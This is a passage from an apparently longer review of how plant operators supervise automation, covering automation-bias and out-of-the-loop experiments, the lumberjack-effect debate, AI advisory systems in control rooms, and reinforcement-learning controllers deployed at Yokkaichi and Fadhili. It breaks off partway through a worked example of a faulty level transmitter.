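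*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment in which 92 participants, in four groups, handled alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The groups had different kinds of help, including a reviewed set of alarms, on-screen procedures and AI support. The main aim was to predict from operators' recorded behaviour whether they would respond correctly, so that a system could give them timely advice. Such a prediction would be useful in an alarm flood, when a supervisor may not notice that a colleague has fallen behind. The prediction alone would not show that the advice was right, or that an overloaded operator would have time to read it.

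*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a language-model assistant for a small reactor test facility. The developers connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to the facility's sensor data and judged its answers in a case study, which was a less demanding test. The model flagged inconsistent readings, such as negative flow rates, and asked for more information when a situation was ambiguous. The developers state that it reduces operators' mental workload, but they assessed the model's answers, not operators at work.

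Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so its mistakes are weak evidence of what an assistant could do now. The choice of test matters more, because a negative flow is obviously impossible, while the false readings at Milford Haven, Texas City and Toledo were all believable. An assistant would have caught them only by comparing instruments, for instance by noticing that naphtha appeared to be leaving one column but not reaching the next.

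*OperAItor* (2026) has language-model agents handle faults in a simulated chemical process. The process has 22 alarms with priorities and deadbands, and separate protective trips that an agent cannot clear by acknowledging an alarm. The agents have to find the underlying condition, which the crews at Milford Haven and Toledo had no time to do, instead of treating each alarm as a separate problem. But the simulated plant is small, with about a hundredth as many alarms as Milford Haven. A simulation also cannot show what happens when a board operator has to decide during an alarm flood whether to trust the agents' diagnosis.

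## Why people lose track of automation: theory and experiments

Board operators supervise automation that nearly always works, and psychologists have studied for decades how this affects people. Their main worry is that the more a machine does, the worse its supervisors become at noticing failures and taking over. Testing this requires comparing similar crews with different amounts of automation, which is possible in experiments but not in studies of accidents. Experiments with students on small simulators support the worry fairly well, but the evidence from professional crews on realistic simulators is much less clear.

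### Bainbridge's argument

Most later work starts from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants by a psychologist at University College London. Its first premise is that engineers automate a plant partly because they consider operators unreliable, yet leave operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. For instance, normal running may be automatic while start-ups and abnormal conditions remain manual.

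The eight accidents fit this premise. Three happened during start-ups (Texas City, Institute and Moerdijk), four during upsets, and only Buncefield during routine operation. But start-ups and upsets would be dangerous under manual control too, so the pattern does not show that automation made them more dangerous.

The second premise is that operators lose the practice they need for those hard cases. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. An operator who has only watched the automation for years may become inexperienced again. If the readings swing after that operator takes over, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was too large.

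Operators' knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire the same skills.

The paper gives no figures for how fast these skills fade, but Texas City gives an idea of how little practice operators can get. The tower there had 19 start-ups in five years. If four crews shared them equally, each crew did about one a year. More practice of the same kind might not have helped, though, because crews usually filled the tower beyond the range of its level transmitter, where they couldn't see how the level responded to what they did.

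Operators who take over suddenly also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Someone controlling a process by hand builds up this picture over time, remembering recent decisions and predictions as well as readings. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. At Three Mile Island, the crew cut back the emergency injection less than five minutes after the feedwater pumps began to stop.

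The third premise is that people cannot do the monitoring that automation leaves to them. Even highly motivated people cannot stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, as when a level controller keeps opening a valve further to compensate for a clogging pipe.

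Bainbridge argues that monitoring an advanced computer is an "impossible task". The computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. A person can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two conflict.

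This claim goes too far, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. An operator can see that liquid is entering a tower and none is leaving without reproducing a controller's calculations. The claim is more convincing where no such check exists, for example when a computer chooses among several safe set points for reasons that will matter only hours later. The limit on attention also explains little about the four main accidents, in which most of the operators were busy with the wrong problem rather than watching a screen on which little changed.

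Bainbridge's remedies follow from the argument. A plant that is cheap and simple to shut down should shut down automatically. Automation should fail obviously and report unusual changes in the variables it controls. If operators must monitor its decisions, it should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Operators should control the process by hand for a short time each shift or, if they can't, practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should cover general strategies for solving problems. The most successful automation may need the most spending on operator training, because operators rarely have to correct it.

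### Norman's reply: poor feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman accepted much of this, but argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that operators lose track because automation gives them too little feedback, not because too much is automated. His main example is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in an outer engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet (9,600 metres) before the crew recovered it.

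Norman then imagines a captain handing the controls to a first officer instead of an autopilot. The captain is not flying in either case, but a first officer who had to keep correcting to one side would probably mention it. On this view, an autopilot that reported its growing corrections would have kept the crew informed without giving them more flying to do.

Another of Norman's cases weakens the comparison. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated and the first officer did not realise, partly because the captain rarely answered callouts anyway. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman uses the case to show that poor feedback can cause an accident without any automation. It also shows that human colleagues do not reliably provide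 feedback. At Toledo, the board operators were talking to the outside crew by radio but never mentioned the naphtha.

People can also miss feedback that is present. The autopilot in the 747 physically turned the control wheel as it compensated, so the crew could have seen the problem developing. Norman acknowledges this and concludes that feedback must also attract attention, but admits that more alarms were not the answer and that nobody yet knew how to do it well.

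Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested Norman's remedy by making the automation's activity visible to operators. This helped when the automation controlled individual components, but the benefits did not reappear in a third experiment, where the automation carried out the steps of a procedure. The remedy therefore has good support for something like a single control loop, but less for automation that takes over a whole task, where an operator has to understand a plan as well as a valve position.

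### Out of the loop

The *out-of-the-loop* effect is the difficulty people have in taking over a task from automation that has been doing it for them. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a navigation task in which an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from specialists) helped people make decisions. When the expert system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness, the knowledge of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. In a plant, situation awareness is close to having a correct mental model of the plant's present state.

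Endsley and Kiris considered three explanations: people paid less attention, received different feedback, or processed information passively. Their results best supported the third. People have to work out what a situation means when they choose an action themselves, but may not have to when they approve a machine's choice. This could explain why displaying more information does not always help, since a passive reader can see all of it without working out what it implies.

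If people lose track of automation because they are passive, leaving them some of the decisions should help. Kaber and Endsley (1997) proposed this in a process safety journal, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. But their own evidence is mixed. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) compared many ways of dividing a task between person and computer, and awareness tended to rise with more automation. One possible reason is that automation frees time, which people can spend on understanding the process or on something else.

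### Wrong advice in a simulated life-support plant

In this research, complacency means checking automation too little because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's advice outweigh other available information. It can lead to a commission error, in which a person follows wrong advice, or an omission error, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The board operator at Texas City made an omission error by taking an alarm's silence as proof that the level was falling.

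Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin studied both with AutoCAMS, a simulator of the life-support plant in a space capsule. It automatically controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity until a component fails. The nine possible faults include blocked, leaking and stuck-open valves and a defective sensor. When an alarm sounds, the participant has to identify the fault and order the right repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the affected system by hand. Participants who order the wrong repair have to continue manual control until they find the right one.

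In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave this task to 56 engineering students. Some worked without help, and the rest had one of three aids. The first aid diagnosed the fault, the second also listed what to do, and the third carried out the whole plan once the student approved it. Students could usually check a diagnosis by opening two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute, and checking took time away from that recording.

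All three aids improved performance and reduced workload. When the aid failed completely, students who had used the third aid had trouble managing faults by themselves again. Complacency and automation bias appeared with all three, so even an aid that only diagnoses faults can mislead people. If the groups were equal in size, each had just 14 students, too few to rule out moderate differences among the aids.

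In two earlier studies, Bahner, Manzey and colleagues measured how often people follow a wrong diagnosis in this plant. Manzey and colleagues report that 21 per cent of participants did so in one study and 75 per cent in the other. Most of those who followed it had not fully checked it. Participants who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more likely to skip checks. The two rates differ so much that it is hard to predict one for a real control room, but the findings on checking suggest letting trainees experience a wrong diagnosis before they rely on the aid.

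Some people who checked the advice they were given still followed it when it was wrong. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues identified three ways people come to follow wrong advice. Some do not look at every relevant reading, some see a contradiction but dismiss it, and others open the right reading but do not take it in. A record showing that an operator opened the right screen would therefore not prove that the operator knew what was on it.

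### Whether more automation means a harder fall

The psychologist Christopher Wickens named the broader pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The hypothesis is that more automation improves performance and reduces workload in normal operation, but makes people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation fails. More automation can mean automating a larger share of one step or automating later steps too, such as choosing the action as well as diagnosing the fault.

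The main support is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments published in 2014. Three of its authors defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020). Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the analysis ranked the conditions within each one, treating them as tied unless they differed significantly. It then compared the ranking by amount of automation with the ranking by outcome, using Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is:

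τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If performance improves at every step from less automation to more, τ is 1. If it worsens at every step, τ is −1.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average τ | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
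| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

The benefit in normal operation is clear, but the drawbacks are less certain. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, five showed a loss, four no difference and two a gain. The averages measure how consistently outcomes change with the amount of automation, not how large the changes are, so a τ of −0.34 could represent a delay of one second or one minute.

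The most useful finding for designers seems to be that the harm grows sharply once automation chooses actions as well as analysing information. Six experiments crossed this boundary, but only two, both from Manzey's group, measured performance after a failure. Their average τ for that outcome was −0.90. It is plausible that the effect appears at this boundary, because that is where people stop making the choice themselves, but two experiments from one laboratory are thin support for a general design rule.

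Only three of the 18 experiments tested people with expertise in the task. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but with so few experts it could easily have missed an effect.

### A stuck relief valve in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson, who had tested ecological displays with petrochemical operators, and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the effect in a far more realistic setting. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) describes their experiment with eight licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear control room. A computerised system guided the crews through procedures. Each crew worked without automation and with three increasing degrees of it.

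The fault resembled the one at Three Mile Island. In a later rejoinder to their critics, Skraaning and Jamieson describe how crews spent about 30 minutes testing the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One relief valve stuck open, and the crews were supposed to close the block valve in the same line. A further disturbance, such as a leak or an electrical failure, then brought the relief system into use. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, and the stuck valve caused trouble again.

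The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the amount of automation accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in their awareness scores. More automation did not reduce their workload or make them slower or worse at handling the fault. The lumberjack effect predicts that more automation will lower both awareness and workload and make people worse at handling failures. These results contradict the prediction about awareness and do not support the other two.

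Wickens and colleagues objected that the valve had failed, not the procedure system, which was there to help. In their view, a fair test is one in which the automation disappears or gives wrong instructions. This defence is reasonable, but it limits what the theory can explain about accidents. At Milford Haven, much as in the simulator, a valve stuck while the control system worked as designed. A theory that covers only failures of the automation would leave out that accident and several others.

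Their objection to the awareness measure is stronger. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crew at Three Mile Island had a panel light for their relief valve because it mattered, but they believed the valve was shut when it was open.

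Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the scenario kept returning to the same valve, so operators had to keep its importance in mind. They explain that the questionnaire was a practical substitute for an earlier method based on eye movements, whose scores correlated with a standard awareness test at about 0.5 in two studies. This correlation supports the earlier method more than the questionnaire. The result is better evidence that automation helped crews recognise what was important than evidence that they knew the state of the plant.

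The small number of crews is another problem. By a rough calculation, a comparison of two conditions across eight crews has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.15 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual changes. A smaller effect that still mattered for safety could easily go unnoticed. Skraaning and Jamieson responded by adding data from two more scenarios, which they calculated raised the chance of finding an effect to 94 per cent. They still found none in response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). The 94 per cent depends on the size of effect they assumed, but the reanalysis makes a large effect in this setting unlikely.

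The operators reported that higher automation made it harder to cooperate with the system and left them more out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues think these reports deserved more weight. Skraaning and Jamieson suggest that unfamiliar technology or a dislike of automation could explain them. Both views are plausible. The reports could also be an early sign of a problem that didn't show up in the crews' performance because only eight crews were tested.

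Wickens and colleagues also note that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off. Tao (2021) reports such a trade-off in another experiment, on automated emergency procedures for nuclear plants. At a high level of automation, operating performance was good and mental workload was lower, but operators had less situation awareness.

The nuclear experiment casts doubt on the claim that more automation always makes people worse at handling failures. But nobody in it had to take over from automation that suddenly stopped or gave wrong instructions, so it does not show that a board operator could do so safely. Researchers have also mostly studied a narrow range of failures. Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review of driving research by Kanaan and Donmez, in which only two studies used what they call systemic failures, such as a faulty sensor feeding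 wrong data to automation that otherwise works. That kind of failure was common in the refinery accidents.

### Advice from AI in a chemical control room

An AI system that diagnoses a fault and recommends a response does much the same job as the second aid in the life-support plant. The likely benefits and risks are therefore similar, at least when the operator has little time to check. A simple calculation shows how they compare:

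wrong responses per 100 faults = 100 × (1 − r) × b

Here r is the share of faults that the system diagnoses correctly, and b is the share of wrong diagnoses that operators follow. The formula assumes that operators make no other mistakes. If r is 95 per cent, operators would respond wrongly to about one fault in 100 when b is 21 per cent, the figure from one of the Berlin studies, and to about four in 100 when b is 75 per cent, the figure from the other. If unaided operators would misdiagnose ten in 100, the system is a clear improvement in both cases.

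The average does not show where the remaining errors occur. If the system always misdiagnoses one rare fault, operators would respond wrongly to that fault between 21 and 75 per cent of the time, compared with perhaps 10 per cent without the system. A more accurate system reduces the total number of errors, but operators then see fewer wrong diagnoses and may check the system less often. A plant could therefore have fewer accidents overall but be more vulnerable to faults that its AI system does not recognise.

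The 2025 experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant is the one closest to a real chemical control room. Its main aim was to predict whether people would respond correctly, so it is better evidence about detecting when an operator is struggling than about whether AI advice reduces errors or workload, or improves awareness.

Its groups were also too small to estimate precisely how often people follow wrong advice. If the 92 participants were divided equally among the four groups, and five of the 23 people in one group followed a wrong diagnosis, the rate would be 22 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 7 to 44 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish the two Berlin results from each other, but not to tell whether a new display had cut the rate by a third.

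Unlike the aids in AutoCAMS, a language-model assistant can explain its diagnosis and answer questions. An explanation that points to a specific reading gives the operator something to check, which is what Bainbridge wanted from computers. But a fluent explanation of a wrong diagnosis may make the operator less inclined to check. An experiment could test this by having the assistant give one believable but wrong diagnosis late in a long session and recording whether operators consult an independent instrument before acting.

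### Students, professionals and short sessions

Students are easy to recruit and can all start with the same knowledge, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of an aid. Whether their results apply to professionals depends on what the experiment measures. In the Louisiana alarm tests, the professionals outperformed the students only when alarms came quickly. Experiments with students may therefore exaggerate how quickly an experienced crew would become overloaded.

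Experience gives less protection against wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues describe a simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Correct advice improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them do worse than pilots with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was. Licensed crews in the nuclear simulator also varied widely in how they dealt with the stuck relief valve, and some never found the solution even though the same kind of fault kept coming back.

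Researchers can run experiments with students and then repeat the work with professionals. NRC researchers ran three large experiments with novices on common control room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator. This costs less than using professional crews for every experiment, and it can show which findings depend on inexperience.

Short sessions are harder to correct for. A participant may see several failures in one afternoon, while a board operator may work with a reliable system for months without seeing any. Laboratory experiments could therefore underestimate complacency. On the other hand, they often introduce failures at random, so participants cannot learn when to be suspicious. Real operators can learn which instruments tend to fail. The supervisors at Buncefield knew that their gauge tended to stick, although this did not prevent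 the accident.

A short experiment cannot test Bainbridge's concern that skills fade over a career. The students in the life-support experiment had never seen the plant before, so their trouble after losing the most automated aid came from lack of practice or attention during the study, not from years of disuse. To measure skill decay, researchers would have to train operators, let them supervise automation for months, and then test them without it. A refinery could collect similar evidence by giving its crews the same simulated upset every year and comparing those who had recently run the unit by hand with those who had not.

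## Plants now run by learned controllers

Most of the automation in those experiments followed rules that people had written. A few plants now use learned controllers, whose rules come from training on data or a simulator. One has run part of a chemical plant in Japan since 2022, and a group of them runs a gas-treating unit in Saudi Arabia. The reported energy savings at both plants are large, but nearly all the published evidence comes from the supplier and its customers. It covers performance in much more detail than faults, manual takeovers or operators' understanding of the controller.

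### From readings to valve moves

At regular intervals, a learned controller takes in a set of readings and outputs a valve move or a new set point. Engineers write a formula, called a reward, that scores the state of the plant, and a training program looks for the rule for turning readings into outputs that earns the highest total score over time. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues, 2025) presents this method, reinforcement learning, as a data-driven option for systems too complex or too random for traditional methods.

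A small experiment with water tanks shows each step. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, used a training rig at Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems. Water flows through three tanks in turn, and the task is to hold the last one at 30 per cent by moving a valve upstream of the first. This is hard to do by hand because the level responds late. The controller received six readings (three levels, two flows and the valve position). Every two seconds it changed the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points. The reward was

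R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|)

where L is the level in the last tank. An empty tank earns 0 and a level exactly on target earns 3. Each trial started with the last tank empty and lasted 200 moves, after which the program updated the rule. Thirty trials took about four hours.

By then the controller was opening the valve fully at the start and closing it before the level reached the target, a tactic nobody had programmed. The level settled in 82 seconds, compared with 208 for a conventional loop. The learned controller was less exact, however, with the level then averaging 31.4 per cent, compared with 29.96 under the conventional loop. The comparison somewhat favours the learned controller, because the researchers tuned the conventional loop by a method from 1942 that tends to cause overshoot.

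Those results came from a version that read the instruments four times per move. Another version, with the same reward and tanks, read them once per move and never settled reliably. Its level averaged 26.6 per cent, with a spread of about 12 points. It probably did worse because a single reading does not show whether a level is rising or falling.

A controller that learns by trial and error makes random moves at first, so engineers cannot let it practise on a working distillation column. They train it in a simulator built from design information and plant data, so it can learn only about situations that the simulator reproduces.

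Engineers can also fit the rule to operators' records. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa describes systems that calculate set points from past control data and either enter them or suggest them to operators. This method can make a simulator unnecessary, but the controller copies the operators' habits. A controller fitted to the start-up records at Texas City would have learned to overfill the tower.

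### What an engineer can inspect

An engineer can work out a conventional loop's next valve opening by hand from the set point, the two tuning constants and the recent readings. Model-based control is harder to follow, but its equations describe the process, and an engineer can compare the predicted path with what the plant did. Yokogawa (2023) notes that model-based control works poorly with nonlinear reactions and changes in machinery. The numbers stored in a learned controller usually don't correspond to physical quantities such as a delay or a flow.

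| Controller | What it stores | What an engineer can check | What remains hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional loop | Set point and tuning constants | Every valve move, by hand | Effects on other loops |
| Model-based control | Process equations, limits and costs | Predicted path against actual path | Whether the model still fits an altered plant |
| Learned controller | Numbers fitted in training | Reward, simulator, and response to any chosen readings | Reasons for a move, and responses to readings nobody has tried |

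Some learned controllers are easier to read. *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021) describes training that produced an equation for adjusting the temperature set point of a benchmark reactor. The equation was added to an ordinary controller as a block of code. Deviation from the intended temperature fell by 30 to 38 per cent in three of the four test cases and by only 0.3 per cent in the other. An engineer can read such an equation and calculate its response to a failed sensor, though a long one may be hard to interpret.

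Another option is to keep the model and learn only part of the controller. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026) starts with model-based control and adds a learned estimate of how good the plant's state will be after each decision, so the process equations can still be inspected. It was tested on a simulated reactor.

### Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming

The Japanese and Saudi controllers both use Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. Its core came from robotics, where trials are slow and expensive. *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States* (Cui, 2017) describes using it to teach a robot hand to unscrew a bottle cap.

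The method gives a preference score, Ψ(s, a), to each action a in each state s. The state is the set of readings, and an action might be opening a valve by 1 point. After a move, the program calculates a new score for it:

new Ψ(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) + r + γ × M(s′) − M(s)

r is the reward and s′ is the state that followed. M(s) is the average score of all the actions available in state s, weighted towards the highest, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The score rises if the reward plus the prospects in the new state exceed the prospects in the old one.

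Suppose a move has a score of 2, M(s) is 1.5 and γ is 0.9. If the reward is 1 and M is 2 in the next state, the new score is 2 + 1 + 1.8 − 1.5, or 3.3. If the reward is 0 and M is 0.5 in the next state, the score drops to 0.95.

During training, the program chooses among actions at random, with better odds for higher scores:

probability of a in state s = exp(ηΨ(s, a)) / Σ exp(ηΨ(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. The update rule comes from a calculation that penalises large changes from the previous probabilities, and a smaller η makes the penalty stronger. The penalty stops a few unusual trials from overturning what the program has learned. When Cui tested a related method on a simulated pendulum, a standard method without the penalty needed trials twice as long to reach the same reward.

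The word "kernel" refers to how the program stores the scores. It cannot keep one for every possible combination of readings, so it keeps a selection of points from training and estimates the rest by similarity:

Ψ(x) ≈ α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + …

where x is a set of readings together with an action, x₁ and x₂ are stored points, and the α values are fitted weights. The kernel k is close to 1 for similar points and close to 0 for very different ones. The program stores a new point only if it differs enough from those it already has. For a simulated arm with five joints, fewer than 200 points were enough, whereas a regular grid would have needed about 1.24 million functions.

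An engineer can list the stored points and check whether the plant's present readings resemble any of them. If they do not, every k is near zero and all the scores are nearly equal, so the controller has almost no basis for choosing a move, but it will still choose one. A plant could warn operators when its readings are far from the nearest stored point.

"Factorial" means that the program divides the work among several agents, often one per valve. Matsubara, Cui and colleagues (2021) explain in *Apparatus, Method, Program, and Recording Medium to Output Recommended Control Conditions*, a patent held by Yokogawa and the institute, that this reduces calculation. With ten valves and five possible moves for each, one agent would compare 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 9.8 million, while ten agents would compare five moves each. The agents learn separately from shared readings, so they coordinate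 only indirectly, and an engineer who reviews them one at a time could miss a problem in how they work together.

The patent suggests rewards that combine quality, cost, yield, impurities and energy use. It also allows a term that keeps unrepresentative data, such as readings taken during an alarm, from distorting the training. That makes sense for a controller meant for normal running, but it could leave the controller with little training on upsets. The term is optional, and the patent does not report whether any plant uses it.

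Developers can train and test learned controllers for upsets. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) tested a related algorithm on a commercial simulator of a chemical plant. The model of the same process in *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) includes 36 malfunction scenarios, including failed pumps and heavy rain.

### The butadiene tower at Yokkaichi

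ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber at Yokkaichi in Japan. One of its distillation towers purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. The plant was already highly automated, but operators still adjusted two valves on this tower about every 15 minutes. They were trying to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Conventional control loops and model-based control had not achieved this, partly because rain and snow disturbed the tower.

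The project began in August 2020, when the plant belonged to JSR. Engineers trained the controller on a simulator, then checked its decisions against past plant data, including data recorded during problems. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that they sent a model back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

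The controller then spent six months in advisory mode. Operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. If it made a recommendation every 15 minutes, they saw about 17,500. Control Global does not give the share they rejected, which would be valuable evidence because the controller would have made those moves too in closed loop.

Closed-loop control began on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Yokogawa (2022) made a slightly more guarded claim at the time, that "basically, no human intervention was required". The controller worked within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off and return to ordinary DCS operation. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the principle was never to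 make the AI the only safety barrier.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They evidently left it running each time, so the lack of takeovers reflects their willingness to wait as well as the controller's performance.

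Staff now say that operators feel comfortable with the controller and that people can learn from valve moves "humans would never think of". The interviews do not describe any test of whether operators understand the controller well enough to predict its next move or recognise a bad one. Yokogawa's 2022 release lists "explainable operation" among the benefits of FKDPP without defining it. The engineers' review before installation is better support for that claim, but a board operator may not be able to explain a move during a shift, even if engineers can explain a recorded one at leisure.

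A revised model took over in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. It kept the level within 5 per cent of its target range, and the staff hoped to reach 2 per cent. Yokogawa (2023) announced the following March that ENEOS had formally adopted the controller. Over that year it handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and daily changes in the feed, and it used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

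A saving that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone if the comparison covers similar weather and production rates, but none of these accounts gives the periods compared. It is also unclear how much of the saving came from learning. Some may have come from adjusting both valves far more often than every 15 minutes, which any automatic controller able to handle the tower could do. However, ENEOS had tried other methods without success, so the learned controller made the automation possible.

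### Four years without a reported problem

Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems. That is much stronger evidence than a 35-day trial, but it cannot establish a very low failure rate. If a system runs for n hours without failing, and its failure rate is constant, the 95 per cent upper limit on that rate is roughly

3 / n failures per hour

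Four years of continuous running is about 35,000 hours, so the record is compatible with a failure every 11,700 hours, or about every 16 months. The 35-day trial alone is compatible with one every 12 days. The lowest dangerous failure rate that HSE lets a designer claim for an ordinary control system is one in 100,000 hours. The tower would have to run for about 34 years without a dangerous failure to demonstrate that rate.

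No single plant can wait that long, but suppliers could pool records from many plants. Ten similar towers would run for the same total number of hours in less than three and a half years. The calculation also assumes that the controller stays the same, but ENEOS has revised its model at least once.

The phrase "model-related problems" leaves out equipment faults, and a stuck valve or a false level reading might count as one even if the controller responded badly to it. Neither Control Global's account nor Yokogawa's interviews show how many such faults occurred, how many times operators switched the controller off after the first 35 days, or how well they then ran the tower by hand. Operators once made about 96 rounds of adjustments a day on this tower, so they could be losing a lot of practice.

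The sources also have an interest in reporting a good result. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, which reports a talk at a Yokogawa conference, and the interviews are on Yokogawa's website. ENEOS has less reason than its supplier to exaggerate, and a company would be unlikely to keep a controller for four years if it regularly spoiled the product. The claim that the controller works well in normal operation is therefore credible, but outsiders would need records to check claims about rare faults.

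### Fadhili and other uses

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia went further in 2025 by using several FKDPP agents together. They control a unit that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas with a circulating amine solution, then heats the solution with steam to drive the gases off. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, the companies introduced the agents in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until the agents controlled its core process. As at Yokkaichi, Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to the existing control system to keep its safety functions.

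In initial results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power. These reductions partly overlap, because circulating less amine also takes less steam for heating and less power for pumping. Circulating less amine can leave a smaller margin if the incoming gas suddenly contains more hydrogen sulphide. The companies report a more stable process, but not how much hydrogen sulphide remained in the treated gas, which is the main measure of whether the unit is working.

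The companies also report a "significant decrease" in manual interventions but give no number, so it is unclear whether operators still intervene often enough to stay in practice. They were still evaluating the system when they released these results.

Yokogawa sells the same algorithm for smaller equipment. On an experimental furnace, the learned controller settled in about 10 minutes, while a self-tuned conventional loop took 30. ISA's *Case study AI based autonomous control* describes its use at a Japanese semiconductor plant. At a brewery in Kyoto, the algorithm produced a temperature schedule for fermenting beer, which the brewmaster reviewed and followed by hand. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* reports that fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336 and that the beer met its quality criteria. The brewmaster could inspect the whole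 plan before anyone changed a temperature, which is impossible when a controller has to respond to each new reading.

In the same article, Karthik Gopalakrishnan, who designs digital systems at Yokogawa, describes language models as a source of summaries and recommendations based on operating data, "though not yet for closed-loop control". This is one supplier's account of its own products, and it may soon be out of date because the models improve every few months. Even without being connected to a valve, a language model can influence the process if operators routinely enter whatever it recommends.

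## Which lessons of the accidents apply to learned controllers

None of the eight accidents involved a learned controller, so their lessons apply to plants like those at Yokkaichi and Fadhili only by analogy. The analogy is close for instruments, because a learned controller uses the same transmitters and valves as the loops it replaces. It is weaker for people, because the operators in the accidents mostly misunderstood the plant, while many of the worries about learned controllers are that people will misunderstand the controller.

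### A level reading that falls as the vessel fills

The invented column from the first section can test the analogy for instruments. Feed enters at 100 tonnes an hour, top product leaves at 45 and bottom product at 55, and the outlet valve is 40 per cent open. This time the set point for the level is 85 per cent. A surge then covers the upper connection with hot liquid that is lighter than the liquid the transmitter was calibrated for. The transmitter therefore reads 80 per cent however high the liquid stands, and less if the liquid warms further.

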